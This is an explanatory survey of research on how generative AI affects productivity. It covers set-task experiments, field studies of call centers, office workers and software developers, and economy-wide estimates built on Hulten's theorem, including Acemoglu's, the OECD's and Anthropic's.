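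About half of the consultants, 385 people, developed a new shoe through 18 tasks, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and earned grades about 32% higher. The other 373 had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet pointed to one brand, but details in the interview notes pointed to another. Among consultants without AI, 84.5% chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training, an average drop of 19 percentage points across the two GPT-4 groups.

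The researchers tested both exercises on GPT-4 beforehand and adjusted them until the model did well on the shoe exercise and badly on the brand exercise, so neither the 25% nor the 19 points describes typical consulting work. A newer model might well spot the clue in the interview notes, but consultants would still have no obvious way to tell which tasks are beyond the model they are using.

Graders who did not know the correct brand also rated AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones. Blind grading prevents favoritism, but it catches well-written mistakes only if the graders check the facts. Noy and Zhang's tasks did not require precise facts, and Peng and colleagues did not examine code quality beyond the twelve tests.

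*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's paper on measuring time savings, proposes weighing speed against mistakes by dividing the minutes saved per task by the additional errors per task. The result is how many minutes an error can take to fix before it cancels the time saved. On the brand case, GPT-4 without the training saved 6.8 minutes and produced about 14 more wrong answers per hundred consultants, so the threshold is 49 minutes (6.8 / 0.139). If a wrong recommendation takes longer than that to put right, the consultants would have done better without GPT-4, and a company that backs the wrong brand would probably lose far more than 49 minutes.

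Lijo thinks the consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or may have done little checking because a mistake in an exercise has few consequences. The published results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Checking AI output also takes time. OpenAI announced that its models could do the work in GDPval, its test of professional tasks, roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo notes that in the GDPval paper, the speed-up from GPT-5, a 2025 model, is between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert reviews the output and redoes whatever fails.

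| Participants and task | AI tool | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 programmers, one web server | Copilot (Codex) | 56% less | Not examined |
| 453 professionals, short writing assignments | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 40% less | Grades 18% higher |
| 385 consultants, 18 tasks for a new shoe | GPT-4 | About 25% less | Grades about 32% higher |
| 373 consultants, one brand decision | GPT-4 | 18 to 30% less | 19 points fewer correct |
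| 1,174 Argentine adults, one business problem | GPT-4.1 | 9 to 15% less | Scores 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations higher |
| 100 designers and product managers, three design changes | Figma Make | About 20% less | Had to match a target |

### Who gains most

In the writing, shoe and Argentine experiments, AI helped weaker performers most. Noy and Zhang found that people who wrote a good first text tended to write a good second one, but this link was much weaker with ChatGPT, because people with low first grades improved by one to two points while people with high grades kept theirs and finished sooner. On the shoe tasks, consultants who started in the bottom half improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%. In Argentina, the assistant closed three-quarters of the gap between less-educated and better-educated participants.

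The larger gains for less skilled workers make sense if the model supplies a competent draft, which helps people more when they would struggle to write one. They also mean that an experiment's average gain depends on whom the researchers recruit. A result from novices will probably overstate the gain for an experienced team doing the same work.

The experiments also give some evidence on whether people learn when AI does much of the work. Cruces and colleagues asked follow-up questions with the assistant switched off. People who had used it did no worse than those who hadn't, and the less-educated group did slightly better. But among heavy users, those who had spent longer on the task did far better than those who had rushed. Imas describes a less encouraging experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with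 AI scored 50% on a quiz afterward, against 67% for the others. They finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. A firm that measured only time would miss the loss in learning, which might slow the engineers down later.

### From a set task to a working week

Researchers need tasks that are short, self-contained and easy to grade, and AI tends to be good at those tasks. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their assignments suited ChatGPT because they called for generic writing and people could describe them fully in a short prompt. They expect the direct effect in the real economy to be somewhat lower.

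Research on programmers supports that expectation, though the size of the drop is uncertain. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity. Some studies measured minutes and others counted pieces of code, so Maier and colleagues converted every gain into standard deviations. The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, where programmers work on publicly shared code. The true averages for companies and open-source projects could both be zero.

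Part of that drop may come from measuring the effect in standard deviations. Output in a real job varies widely from person to person and week to week, so the same percentage gain is a smaller fraction of a standard deviation. There were also only three company studies. The combined estimate didn't rise as models improved, but a running average of so few studies changes slowly, and none of them is from 2026.

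An experiment also can't show whether people would choose to use the tool on their own. Researchers provide it, explain it and suggest trying it. In the ChatGPT group 80% tried it, as did 84% of those offered the assistant in Argentina, but few of the Microsoft developers offered Copilot signed up at first. When Noy and Zhang followed up with their participants after two months, 42% of the ChatGPT group had used it for their real job in the past week, compared with 27% of the others. In an earlier follow-up, about a third of the nonusers said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

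Even if a time saving carries over fully from the experiment to the job, it applies only to the part of the week spent on that task. Suppose an office worker spends four hours of a 40-hour week on the kind of writing that Noy and Zhang assigned. A 40% saving frees 1.6 hours, or 4% of the week. If the worker then spends half an hour on fact-checking that the experiment left out, the saving falls to 1.1 hours, or just under 3%. Even if AI did all the writing instantly and perfectly, it would free only 10% of the week. To free 40%, it would have to save an average of 40% of the time on everything the worker does, including meetings.

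A set task also cannot show whether people would use the time they save for other work. A programmer who finished the web server early was free to leave. Noy and Zhang point out that office workers usually earn promotion over years, which may reward visible effort more than speed. Finding out how people use the 1.6 hours requires studying them in their own jobs.

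## Field studies in call centers, offices and software teams

Studies of people at their own jobs include the interruptions, the checking of AI output and the reluctance to use AI that a half-hour exercise leaves out. But researchers give up control over what people work on, and they usually have to measure output by whatever the employer's software already records, such as chats resolved or pieces of code submitted.

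### Two hours less email

*Frontier Radar #2*, a report from the AI news site The Decoder, describes an experiment that comes close to tracking where the office worker's 1.6 hours go. Eleanor Dillon and coauthors studied 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, some of whom were randomly chosen to get Microsoft's Copilot for office software (a different product from GitHub Copilot, which programmers use). In the second half of the six-month study, people who actively used it spent about two hours less a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers found no clear sign that the time went to other tasks or that working patterns changed more broadly.

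Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, but that figure is for active users. A company that buys a license for everyone would save less time per license.

The drop in after-hours work suggests that workers kept some of the time they saved. Someone who no longer has to clear an inbox at nine in the evening is better off and produces more per hour worked. But the employer gets the same output for the same salary, and statistics based on contracted hours would show no change.

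The result also reflects which habits a worker can change alone, since one person can answer email faster but shortening a meeting takes the agreement of everyone in it. McKinsey's usual explanation, that companies need to redesign their workflows first, may be right, but the experiment can't test it because the lottery decided which workers got Copilot, not which companies reorganized around it.

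### The call center rollout

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a better measure of output because call centers count how many issues each agent resolves. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT, and teams got access to it in different months.

Because teams got the assistant in different months, its effect can be separated from other changes. Suppose one team gets the assistant in March, and its agents go from 2.0 issues an hour in February to 2.4 in April. Over the same two months, agents who won't get it until the summer go from 1.9 to 2.0. Something else, perhaps easier questions, raised everyone's output by 0.1, so the assistant's effect is 0.3. These numbers are invented, but the real estimate of 0.30 comes from comparisons of this type, made across all the start dates. With a single start date, a product launch or holiday rush that affected only that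 team could produce the same pattern. Such a coincidence is much less likely to recur every time another team starts.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also charted output by months on the job for agents who had the assistant from their first month, agents who never had it, and agents who got it in their fifth month. If the assistant causes the gain, the agents who got it in month five should match those without it for the first four months and then outperform them. Agents with the assistant did as well two months into the job as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

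Gains varied widely around the 15% average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more issues per hour. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the gain for novices at 34%, which people still quote as "about a third". The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. As in the set-task experiments, the average depends on the mix of people. If newcomers made up a fifth of the staff and gained 30% while no one else gained anything, the whole center would gain about 6%.

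Novices most likely gained so much because the assistant passes on what good agents already do. After the rollout, the less skilled agents began to write more like the highly skilled ones, and agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more. Gains were largest on moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom met but which came up often enough in the company's data for the system to have learned about them.

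When technical faults took the assistant offline, agents still did better than they had before the rollout, especially those who had used it longest and followed it most closely. This is more encouraging than the experiment in which programmers scored lower on a quiz after learning with AI. The comparison is loose, though, because the agents had months of practice on the same type of problem, while the programmers had one session with an unfamiliar library.

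Customers were more polite to agents who had the assistant and asked for a manager less often, and fewer of the newer agents quit. The 15% figure doesn't include these effects. A call center that keeps its staff longer spends less on hiring and training, so the figure probably leaves out some of the value to the company.

The measured gain may also leave out a harm that appears later. The best agents followed the assistant's suggestions more and more over time, even though doing so made their conversations slightly worse. If they stop finding their own answers to new problems, the next version of the assistant will have less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this possibility, but their data cover too short a period to settle it.

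The study also covers only one company, and the setting favors the tool. Imas points out that the work is text-heavy and easy to measure, and that the tool is well suited to picking up patterns from past conversations. It has much less to learn from in an office where the problems are different every week.

### Pull requests and one Google assignment

Software companies appeal to researchers because they record nearly everything their developers do, but none of those records measures how much useful software the developers produce.

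Cui and colleagues pooled randomized trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The 26% gain they report is in completed pull requests. According to Imas, developers also made 13.6% more commits (bundles of changes recorded together) and ran 38.4% more builds, which turn the code into a working program and test it, while the share of builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points.

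The three counts give different gains for the same developers. The falling build success rate suggests that they tried things out more and checked them less beforehand, which isn't necessarily bad. If 70% of builds succeeded before, the number of successful builds would still have risen by about 27%. But a company that measured productivity by builds would report a gain nearly three times as large as one that measured it by commits.

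The Google trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, measured time instead of counting output. In the summer of 2024, 96 Google engineers used their usual tools to do the same assignment, adding a logging service to ten files of code they hadn't seen before. The trial was therefore halfway between a set task and normal work. Half the engineers switched on three AI features that Google had already released to its staff, and the other half switched them off.

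Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. The better-known 21% figure is adjusted for seniority and for how much each engineer normally codes. Its margin of error runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it doesn't quite rule out that AI made no difference. A sample of 96 people is small given that individual times ranged from about 4 minutes to four and a half hours.

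More senior engineers and those who code more than five hours a day may have gained more from the tools, but neither difference is firmly established. A larger gain for senior engineers would be the opposite of the call center result, in which less experienced workers gained more. The research team guesses that engineers had to check and correct what the AI wrote, which favors people who know the code well.

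### Nineteen percent slower

METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* in 2025. In it, Becker, Rush and colleagues object to counting pull requests or lines of code, because a developer with AI can write longer code that does the same thing, or split one job into two pull requests. They wanted to set the amount of work before AI could affect it.

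In one field experiment, 16 experienced programmers who maintain large open-source projects listed real jobs their projects needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each job was then randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. The programmers did 246 jobs, averaging two hours each, and earned $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet models.

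Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. A simple comparison of average times gives 34%, but the jobs where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure is adjusted for that.

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. Their work actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%, although they had read a detailed description of the projects and the programmers.

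The programmers forecast fairly accurately which jobs would be long and which short, but they misjudged the effect of AI. This matters beyond programming, because top-down estimates rely on expert judgment and company surveys rely on what workers say they saved. Some of the programmers said that working with AI took less effort, which might have felt like less time, though Becker and colleagues list this among the explanations they couldn't settle.

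Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, people spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, reading the AI's output, waiting and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code it wrote.

The setting was among the hardest in software work for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers had worked on them for five years on average. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues say that AI could well speed up work on a new, small project by a large amount.

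Another problem with the sample is that participants chose which jobs to list. One wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they held back jobs that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, along with big open-ended ones that were hard to describe neatly. The coin flip makes the comparison fair for the jobs on the list, but the study didn't measure AI's effect on the jobs left off it.

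### When nobody wants to be in the control group

This problem was much larger in METR's next experiment. METR (2026) describes the new study, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run the code and correct their own mistakes.

In the raw results, returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks both figures probably understate the speed-up, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the improvement.

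The main reason is that developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they left out some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer never finished any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" when used to taking an Uber.

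Suppose a developer has ten jobs, and AI halves the time on four of them and saves 5% on the other six. The true average saving is 23%. If the developer keeps two of the four jobs where AI helps most out of the experiment, it measures about 16%, and if all four are kept out, it measures 5%. As AI improves, developers have more such jobs to hold back.

METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers ran several agents at once and did other things while they waited, so they could no longer say how long a single task had taken.

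*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates an overall speed-up of about 6%. The estimate rises to about 20% under deliberately high assumptions about the missing people and jobs. The paper presents neither figure as a best guess. Together, the two studies support the conclusion that the 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and should not be used for later ones.

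METR considered several fixes, each with a drawback. Assigning each person to work entirely with or without AI would stop participants from holding back jobs, but even more of them would refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same fixed task would bring back the artificial exercises that METR had set out to avoid. A shorter, stricter experiment might work, but METR would have to pay more for it.

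### From code written to software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects, and worked out when each one first used an AI coding tool. Lacking a control group from the same period, they paired each adopter with a developer who had been about equally active one year earlier. This avoids treating developers who may be using AI privately in 2025 as non-users, since nobody was using the 2025 agents in 2024.

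The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot introduced in 2022, suggests the next few lines as the developer types. Agents that work alongside the developer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, edit several files on instruction while the developer watches and approves. Agents that work alone, such as the cloud version of OpenAI's Codex, complete a whole assignment and then submit a pull request. Demirer and colleagues measured activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, because people try out a new tool intensively in the first weeks before their use levels off.

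| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not applicable | 30% |

A release is a finished version of the software that the developer publishes for others to use, and agents working alone can't publish one. Newer tools raise activity far more than older ones, but most of the increase doesn't carry through to releases. The sums are rough because they add up percentages from different groups of people in different years, though the pattern also holds within each generation of tools. For autocomplete, the gain in releases is a little over a quarter of the gain in commits,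 and for agents working alongside developers, it is under a fifth.

The gain in releases is also less certain than the others, because most developers hadn't published any in the months before adoption and so were left out of the calculation. Developers who adopted Claude Code published 29% more releases, while those who adopted Copilot's agent or Codex published about as many as before. Claude Code may be a better tool or may have attracted better developers, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

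Why does so much get lost? Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage combines material from the stage below with human effort, such as reviewing, coordinating and deciding what belongs together. If the stage below grows by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The 0.75 is the weight of the incoming material, and the 0.25 is the weight of human effort. The exponent comes from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity at 0.25, which is low, so extra code is a poor replacement for the attention needed to check it.

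Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so A is 3.28, and the formula gives 55% more files, compared with a measured gain of 51%. Feeding each result back into the formula gives 30% more commits (36% measured), 19% more pull requests (11%), 13% more projects (14%) and 9% more releases (10%). This is a good fit for a formula with only two adjustable numbers, although those numbers were chosen to fit these results.

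The formula also implies that even unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9%, which autocomplete had already nearly achieved. Agents got further because they also help with later stages, by assembling changes and preparing pull requests. The model simplifies by assuming that every stage works the same way and that people don't shift their effort to wherever work piles up. If they did, more of the gain would reach releases. Demirer told MIT Sloan that companies should look for places where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there.

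### How far to trust the commit counts

The 109% rise in commits is hard to reconcile with the 19% slowdown METR found on fixed jobs, even allowing for the newer tools that many of these developers adopted. Part of the explanation is that people tend to pick up a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work or are excited about a project, so their commits would have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two products that contain no AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro showed no lasting increase after an initial burst. Those who started using Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, made 23% more commits, though some of that may be a real effect of Docker. Even if the whole 23% came from enthusiasm, most of the 109% would remain.

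A second reason is the averaging method. The 109% averages each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 33. The least active quarter of developers gained 217% and the most active quarter 62%. Weighting the four groups by how much they normally produce lowers the gain to roughly 70%, which is a better measure of the change in total coding, though the 109% better reflects a typical user's experience.

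The model also doesn't explain all the results of the three-company trial. In the trial, autocomplete raised pull requests about twice as much as commits, while in this study it raised commits three times as much as pull requests. Demirer and Musolff worked on both studies. The trial's wide margin of error could explain the gap between the two pull request estimates, but because the trial was randomized, its results are a reason not to take the exact shape of the decline too literally.

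There is better support for the idea that the increase fades before it reaches users. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores where Demirer and colleagues could measure it. On the App Store, the share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them, since users have no more time than before.

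Getting 30% more releases from the same labor would mean 23% less labor per release, which is near the bottom of McKinsey's 2023 range of 20 to 45% of software spending. That gain took three generations of tools, among people keen enough to adopt them. The comparison also assumes that the extra releases are worth as much as the old ones, and evidence from the app stores gives some reason to doubt this. But the study covers only public projects. An extra release might well be worth more in software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't have to attract outside users.

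### Sales and profits

A few field experiments measure money instead of activity. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven of them from a large online retailer that ships goods across borders. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the company added generative AI to seven parts of its business, each time for a randomly chosen set of shoppers or products. Some of the experiments covered tens of millions of users.

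The biggest gain came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought, which raised sales by 16.3% among shoppers who had it. AI that interpreted search requests or wrote product descriptions raised sales by 2 to 3%, and AI-written titles for Google advertisements made no detectable difference. In two areas without detailed sales data, AI helped sellers win 15% more disputes over refunds and raised customers' satisfaction with translated live chat by 5.2%. The four uses that clearly increased sales added up to about $5 a year per consumer.

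The chatbot's 16.3% gain was measured against a group of shoppers who had no one, human or machine, to ask before they bought. The experiment therefore measures the value of answering shoppers' questions, and a shop that already employs people to do that would gain less in sales, though it might save on wages. For search, the AI was compared with a working system, and the gain was 2 to 3%. Realized gains depend on what was there before, which estimates built from a list of uses tend to ignore.

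The company's managers had also picked the seven uses because they looked promising, so the average doesn't represent AI's effect on a random part of the business. One of the five researchers worked for the retailer and two others consulted for it. Still, sales records are a far more objective measure than self-reported time. Shoppers don't seem to have regretted buying, since they returned no more goods than before and rated their purchases no lower. More of them bought something, but each buyer spent about the same amount.

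AI that raises one company's sales may not help a small business that has to work out alone how to use it. Imas describes a five-month experiment by Nicholas Otis and coauthors, who gave Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business adviser through the messaging app WhatsApp. Among the 640 participants, those with the adviser earned no more on average than those who received a standard business guide. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those who were struggling did 8 to 10% worse. The weakest workers gained most in the call center, but the software there suggested replies to specific questions. A shop owner who asks a vague question gets a list of ideas and has to judge which of them suit the shop, and the struggling owners may have lacked that judgment.

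The retail experiments were short, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that novelty could explain some of the effect. A longer experiment would also have to account for sales taken from competitors. A shopper who buys a lamp after getting a quick answer from the chatbot might otherwise have bought a similar lamp from another site. In that case the retailer's sales go up, but the economy produces no more lamps than before.

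## Scaling task results up to the whole economy

An office worker who saves 40% of the time on a tenth of the week's work saves 4% of the week. Economists scale experiments up to a whole country in the same way, by multiplying the share of all work that AI speeds up by the saving on that work. Their estimates of the productivity gain over ten years range from 0.66% to about 20%. Since they use much the same formula and overlapping experiments, most of the difference comes from a few inputs, and some comes from applying the formula to changes too large for it.

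### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten supplied the justification for this multiplication in 1978. According to Hulten's theorem, when an activity becomes slightly cheaper, TFP for the whole economy rises by the percentage saved times the activity's size relative to GDP. If several activities get cheaper at once, the contributions add up:

TFP gain ≈ (share of activity 1 × saving on activity 1) + (share of activity 2 × saving on activity 2) + …

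Suppose a country spends 2% of its GDP on translation, and translation becomes 10% cheaper. The country can buy as much translation as before and have 0.2% of GDP left over for other things, so its TFP rises by 0.2%.

For a small change, where the translators go and how publishers respond hardly matter to the estimate. In a well-functioning economy, an hour of work is worth about the same in translation as in its next best use, so moving a few hours between them changes little. But the theorem assumes that the spare translators find other work, so it overstates the gain if they stay idle.

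For AI, economists usually break the calculation into four factors, which *AI Economics* (2026), an online explainer, sets out roughly like this:

TFP gain ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those where AI is worth its cost × labor's share of cost × gain per task

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu reaches 0.66% in these steps:

| Step | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of the economy | 19.9% | Ratings by Eloundou and colleagues |
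| Share of those that AI can do profitably within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision costs |
| Tasks affected | 4.6% | 19.9% × 23% |
| Labor saved on each affected task | 27% | Average of the call center and writing experiments |
| Labor's share of the cost of those tasks | About 53% | Implied by the next line |
| Total cost saved on each affected task | 14.4% | 27% × 53% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 4.6% × 14.4% |

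MIT Sloan, in its account of the paper, used the 4.6% to state that AI will profitably perform only about 5% of tasks within ten years. The 27% is the midpoint between the 14% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported and the 40% that Noy and Zhang found. Labor's share matters because, in this calculation, AI saves people's time but not the offices and equipment they use. Acemoglu's 2024 draft used a slightly higher labor share, 57%, and therefore had a slightly higher result, 0.71%.

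Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Writing a press release is one example, since AI can learn from many good ones and people largely agree on what makes one good. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends on context, and nobody has a clear record of which past decisions were correct. Allowing for these tasks lowers his estimate to 0.53%, about a fifth lower. The estimate would fall by that much if, for example, a quarter of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved only a fifth as much on them as on the easy ones.

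A common shortcut for converting a TFP gain into a GDP gain is to divide it by labor's share of national income. With a share of 0.6, the 0.66% becomes 1.1%, the bottom of Acemoglu's range for GDP. The top of the range, 1.6%, allows for more investment.

### Changing the inputs

Anyone can redo this calculation with other inputs. Each row below keeps labor's share of cost at 53% and changes one or more of the other three:

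| Exposed tasks | Share where AI pays | Labor saved per task | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 25% | 23% | 27% | 0.83% |
| 20% | 23% | 40% | 0.98% |
| 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 100% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 23% | 100% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 50% | 40% | 2.7% |

The second row uses Goldman Sachs' exposure share, which adds less than a fifth of a point, so exposure explains very little of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the bank's. The bank's estimate is much larger because Hatzius and colleagues don't test whether AI is worth its cost once it is widespread, and because they apply a gain of 2 to 3% a year to all the work of 63% of workers.

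The share of tasks where AI is profitable could change the estimate most. Raising it from 23% to 100% more than quadruples the estimate. Improving AI on the same tasks has a smaller effect. Even if AI did all the labor on Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks for free, TFP would rise by only 2.4%, because those tasks are such a small part of the economy. A much larger gain requires companies to use AI on many more tasks.

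### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. Suppose AI halves the cost of a task that makes up 10% of all costs. If people keep buying the same mix of goods, total costs fall by 5% and the economy can produce 5.3% more. If they buy more of whatever got cheaper, so that they still spend 10% on it, the economy produces 7.2% more. Describing the same change as a doubling of output per hour and multiplying 10% by 100% gives 10%, which is right only if buyers shift strongly toward the cheaper product. When a task gets just 2% cheaper, all three methods give about 0.2%.

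*Miracle or Myth*, an OECD study by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), deals with this problem by modeling how people's spending changes. It reports that TFP in the US computer and electronics industry rose by about 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. Multiplying the initial 2.2% share by 800% gives a gain of 17.6% for the whole economy. Applying the theorem in small steps and updating the share each time gives between 3.7% and 4.8%.

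Acemoglu's 27% has a milder version of the same problem, since it averages a 14% rise in output per hour with a 40% fall in time per task. Filippucci and colleagues point out in the appendix to a later paper that saving 40% of the time means 67% more output per hour. The two experiments average about 40% if both are measured as output, which would raise Acemoglu's result to 0.98%, and about 26% if both are measured as time saved, which would leave it almost unchanged. The best figure lies in between and depends on how much more people buy as prices fall. The choice of unit can't explain a gap of ten or thirty times.

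The multiplication also treats tasks as separate, though many depend on one another. AI can write an inspector's report quickly, but the inspector still has to drive to the house, so the number of inspections may hardly change. The theorem also leaves out the value of new products and of research that speeds up later discoveries, because it counts only savings on what the economy already does.

### The OECD's sector model

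Filippucci and colleagues start with a multiplication like Acemoglu's but do it separately for each sector. For finance, they multiply a 30% gain per task by the share of the sector's tasks that AI can speed up and by the share of companies that will have adopted AI in ten years. The 30% is a cautious choice, since the average gain across seven workplace studies was 37%, or 31% without the three that tested coding. They then use a model of how sectors buy from one another and how prices respond, so that cheaper legal work, for example, also lowers costs for a builder who needs a contract.

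The OECD model's main scenarios add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth. The low scenario adds 2.5% to TFP over the decade, nearly four times Acemoglu's 0.66%, although it assumes almost the same gain per task and the same 23% for the share of AI use that materializes. About half of the difference is because the OECD model treats labor and capital as a single input, so the full 30% gain per task counts as a saving on both. The rest comes from a wider measure of exposure to AI and from benefits that pass between sectors.

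The biggest difference between the low and high scenarios is the share of companies assumed to adopt AI, which is 23% in the low scenario and 40% in the high one. Both rates are based on comparisons with how electricity, computers and the internet spread. The higher rate alone multiplies the gain by 1.7. The high scenario also counts tasks that AI can do only with additional software, which multiplies the gain by about another 1.4. When the study came out in late 2024, official statistics put adoption at between 5 and 15% of companies, depending on the country.

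Filippucci and colleagues also tested how much uneven productivity gains across sectors would slow economic growth, an effect economists call Baumol's growth disease. If AI makes legal advice and accounting very cheap but does little for construction or nursing, people will spend a smaller share of their money on the cheap services, and growth will depend more on the sectors that improve slowly. In one scenario, AI doubles productivity on the tasks it speeds up in the three most exposed sectors and raises it by 14% on such tasks in other sectors. Each sector's overall gain is much smaller, because only 40% of companies adopt AI and it speeds up only some of their tasks.

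The model also implies that growth is lower when workers can't leave the fast-improving sectors. Suppose AI doubles what lawyers can produce and every lawyer stays in law. Clients will buy all the extra contracts only at very low prices, so the extra output is worth little. If some lawyers retrain as nurses, the country still gets plenty of legal work, and it gets more nursing.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) update their estimates in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 65 US industries, and raise the top of their range to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year. They find that uneven progress slows growth only slightly as long as workers can move between sectors or buyers readily switch to whatever gets cheaper.

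### Aghion and Bunel, and Penn Wharton

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with other values from the research literature and got productivity gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a middle estimate of 0.68. The lowest figure is essentially Acemoglu's own result, and the middle one is ten times as large. Because the inputs multiply, a tenfold difference doesn't require extreme assumptions. Raising exposure from 20% to 40%, the share of tasks where AI is profitable from 23% to 69%, and the labor saving from 27% to 46% would be enough.

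The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that estimates the effects of economic policies, has a forecast closer to Acemoglu's. A table in *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (Apollo Academy, 2026), published by the investment firm Apollo, lists the group's estimate as 1.5% by 2035 and 3% by 2055, with a yearly boost that peaks at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. It attributes the low figures to gradual and conservative assumptions about adoption. The table also lists Aghion and Bunel at 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year, well below their own middle estimate, so its summaries need some caution.

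### Anthropic's conversations

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, can see what people use its AI for, which the economists above could not. For *Estimating productivity gains*, published in November 2025, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with Claude. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude cut that by 80%. In one extreme case, people did an estimated 4.5 hours of curriculum planning in 11 minutes.

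Anthropic matched the tasks to occupations, weighted them by wages and applied Hulten's theorem. It estimated that AI would raise annual US labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points over ten years, roughly doubling the recent rate, and total factor productivity growth by 1.1 points.

Anthropic's total gain of 18% is about sixteen times Acemoglu's result because Anthropic assumes every company adopts AI, while Acemoglu counts 23% of exposed tasks, and because Anthropic's saving per task is much larger. Exposure again doesn't explain the gap. An 80% time saving means five times as much output per hour, or 1.61 in the natural logarithms that Anthropic uses, so an 18% gain implies that the tasks in the sample make up only about 11% of US wages, about half of Acemoglu's exposed share.

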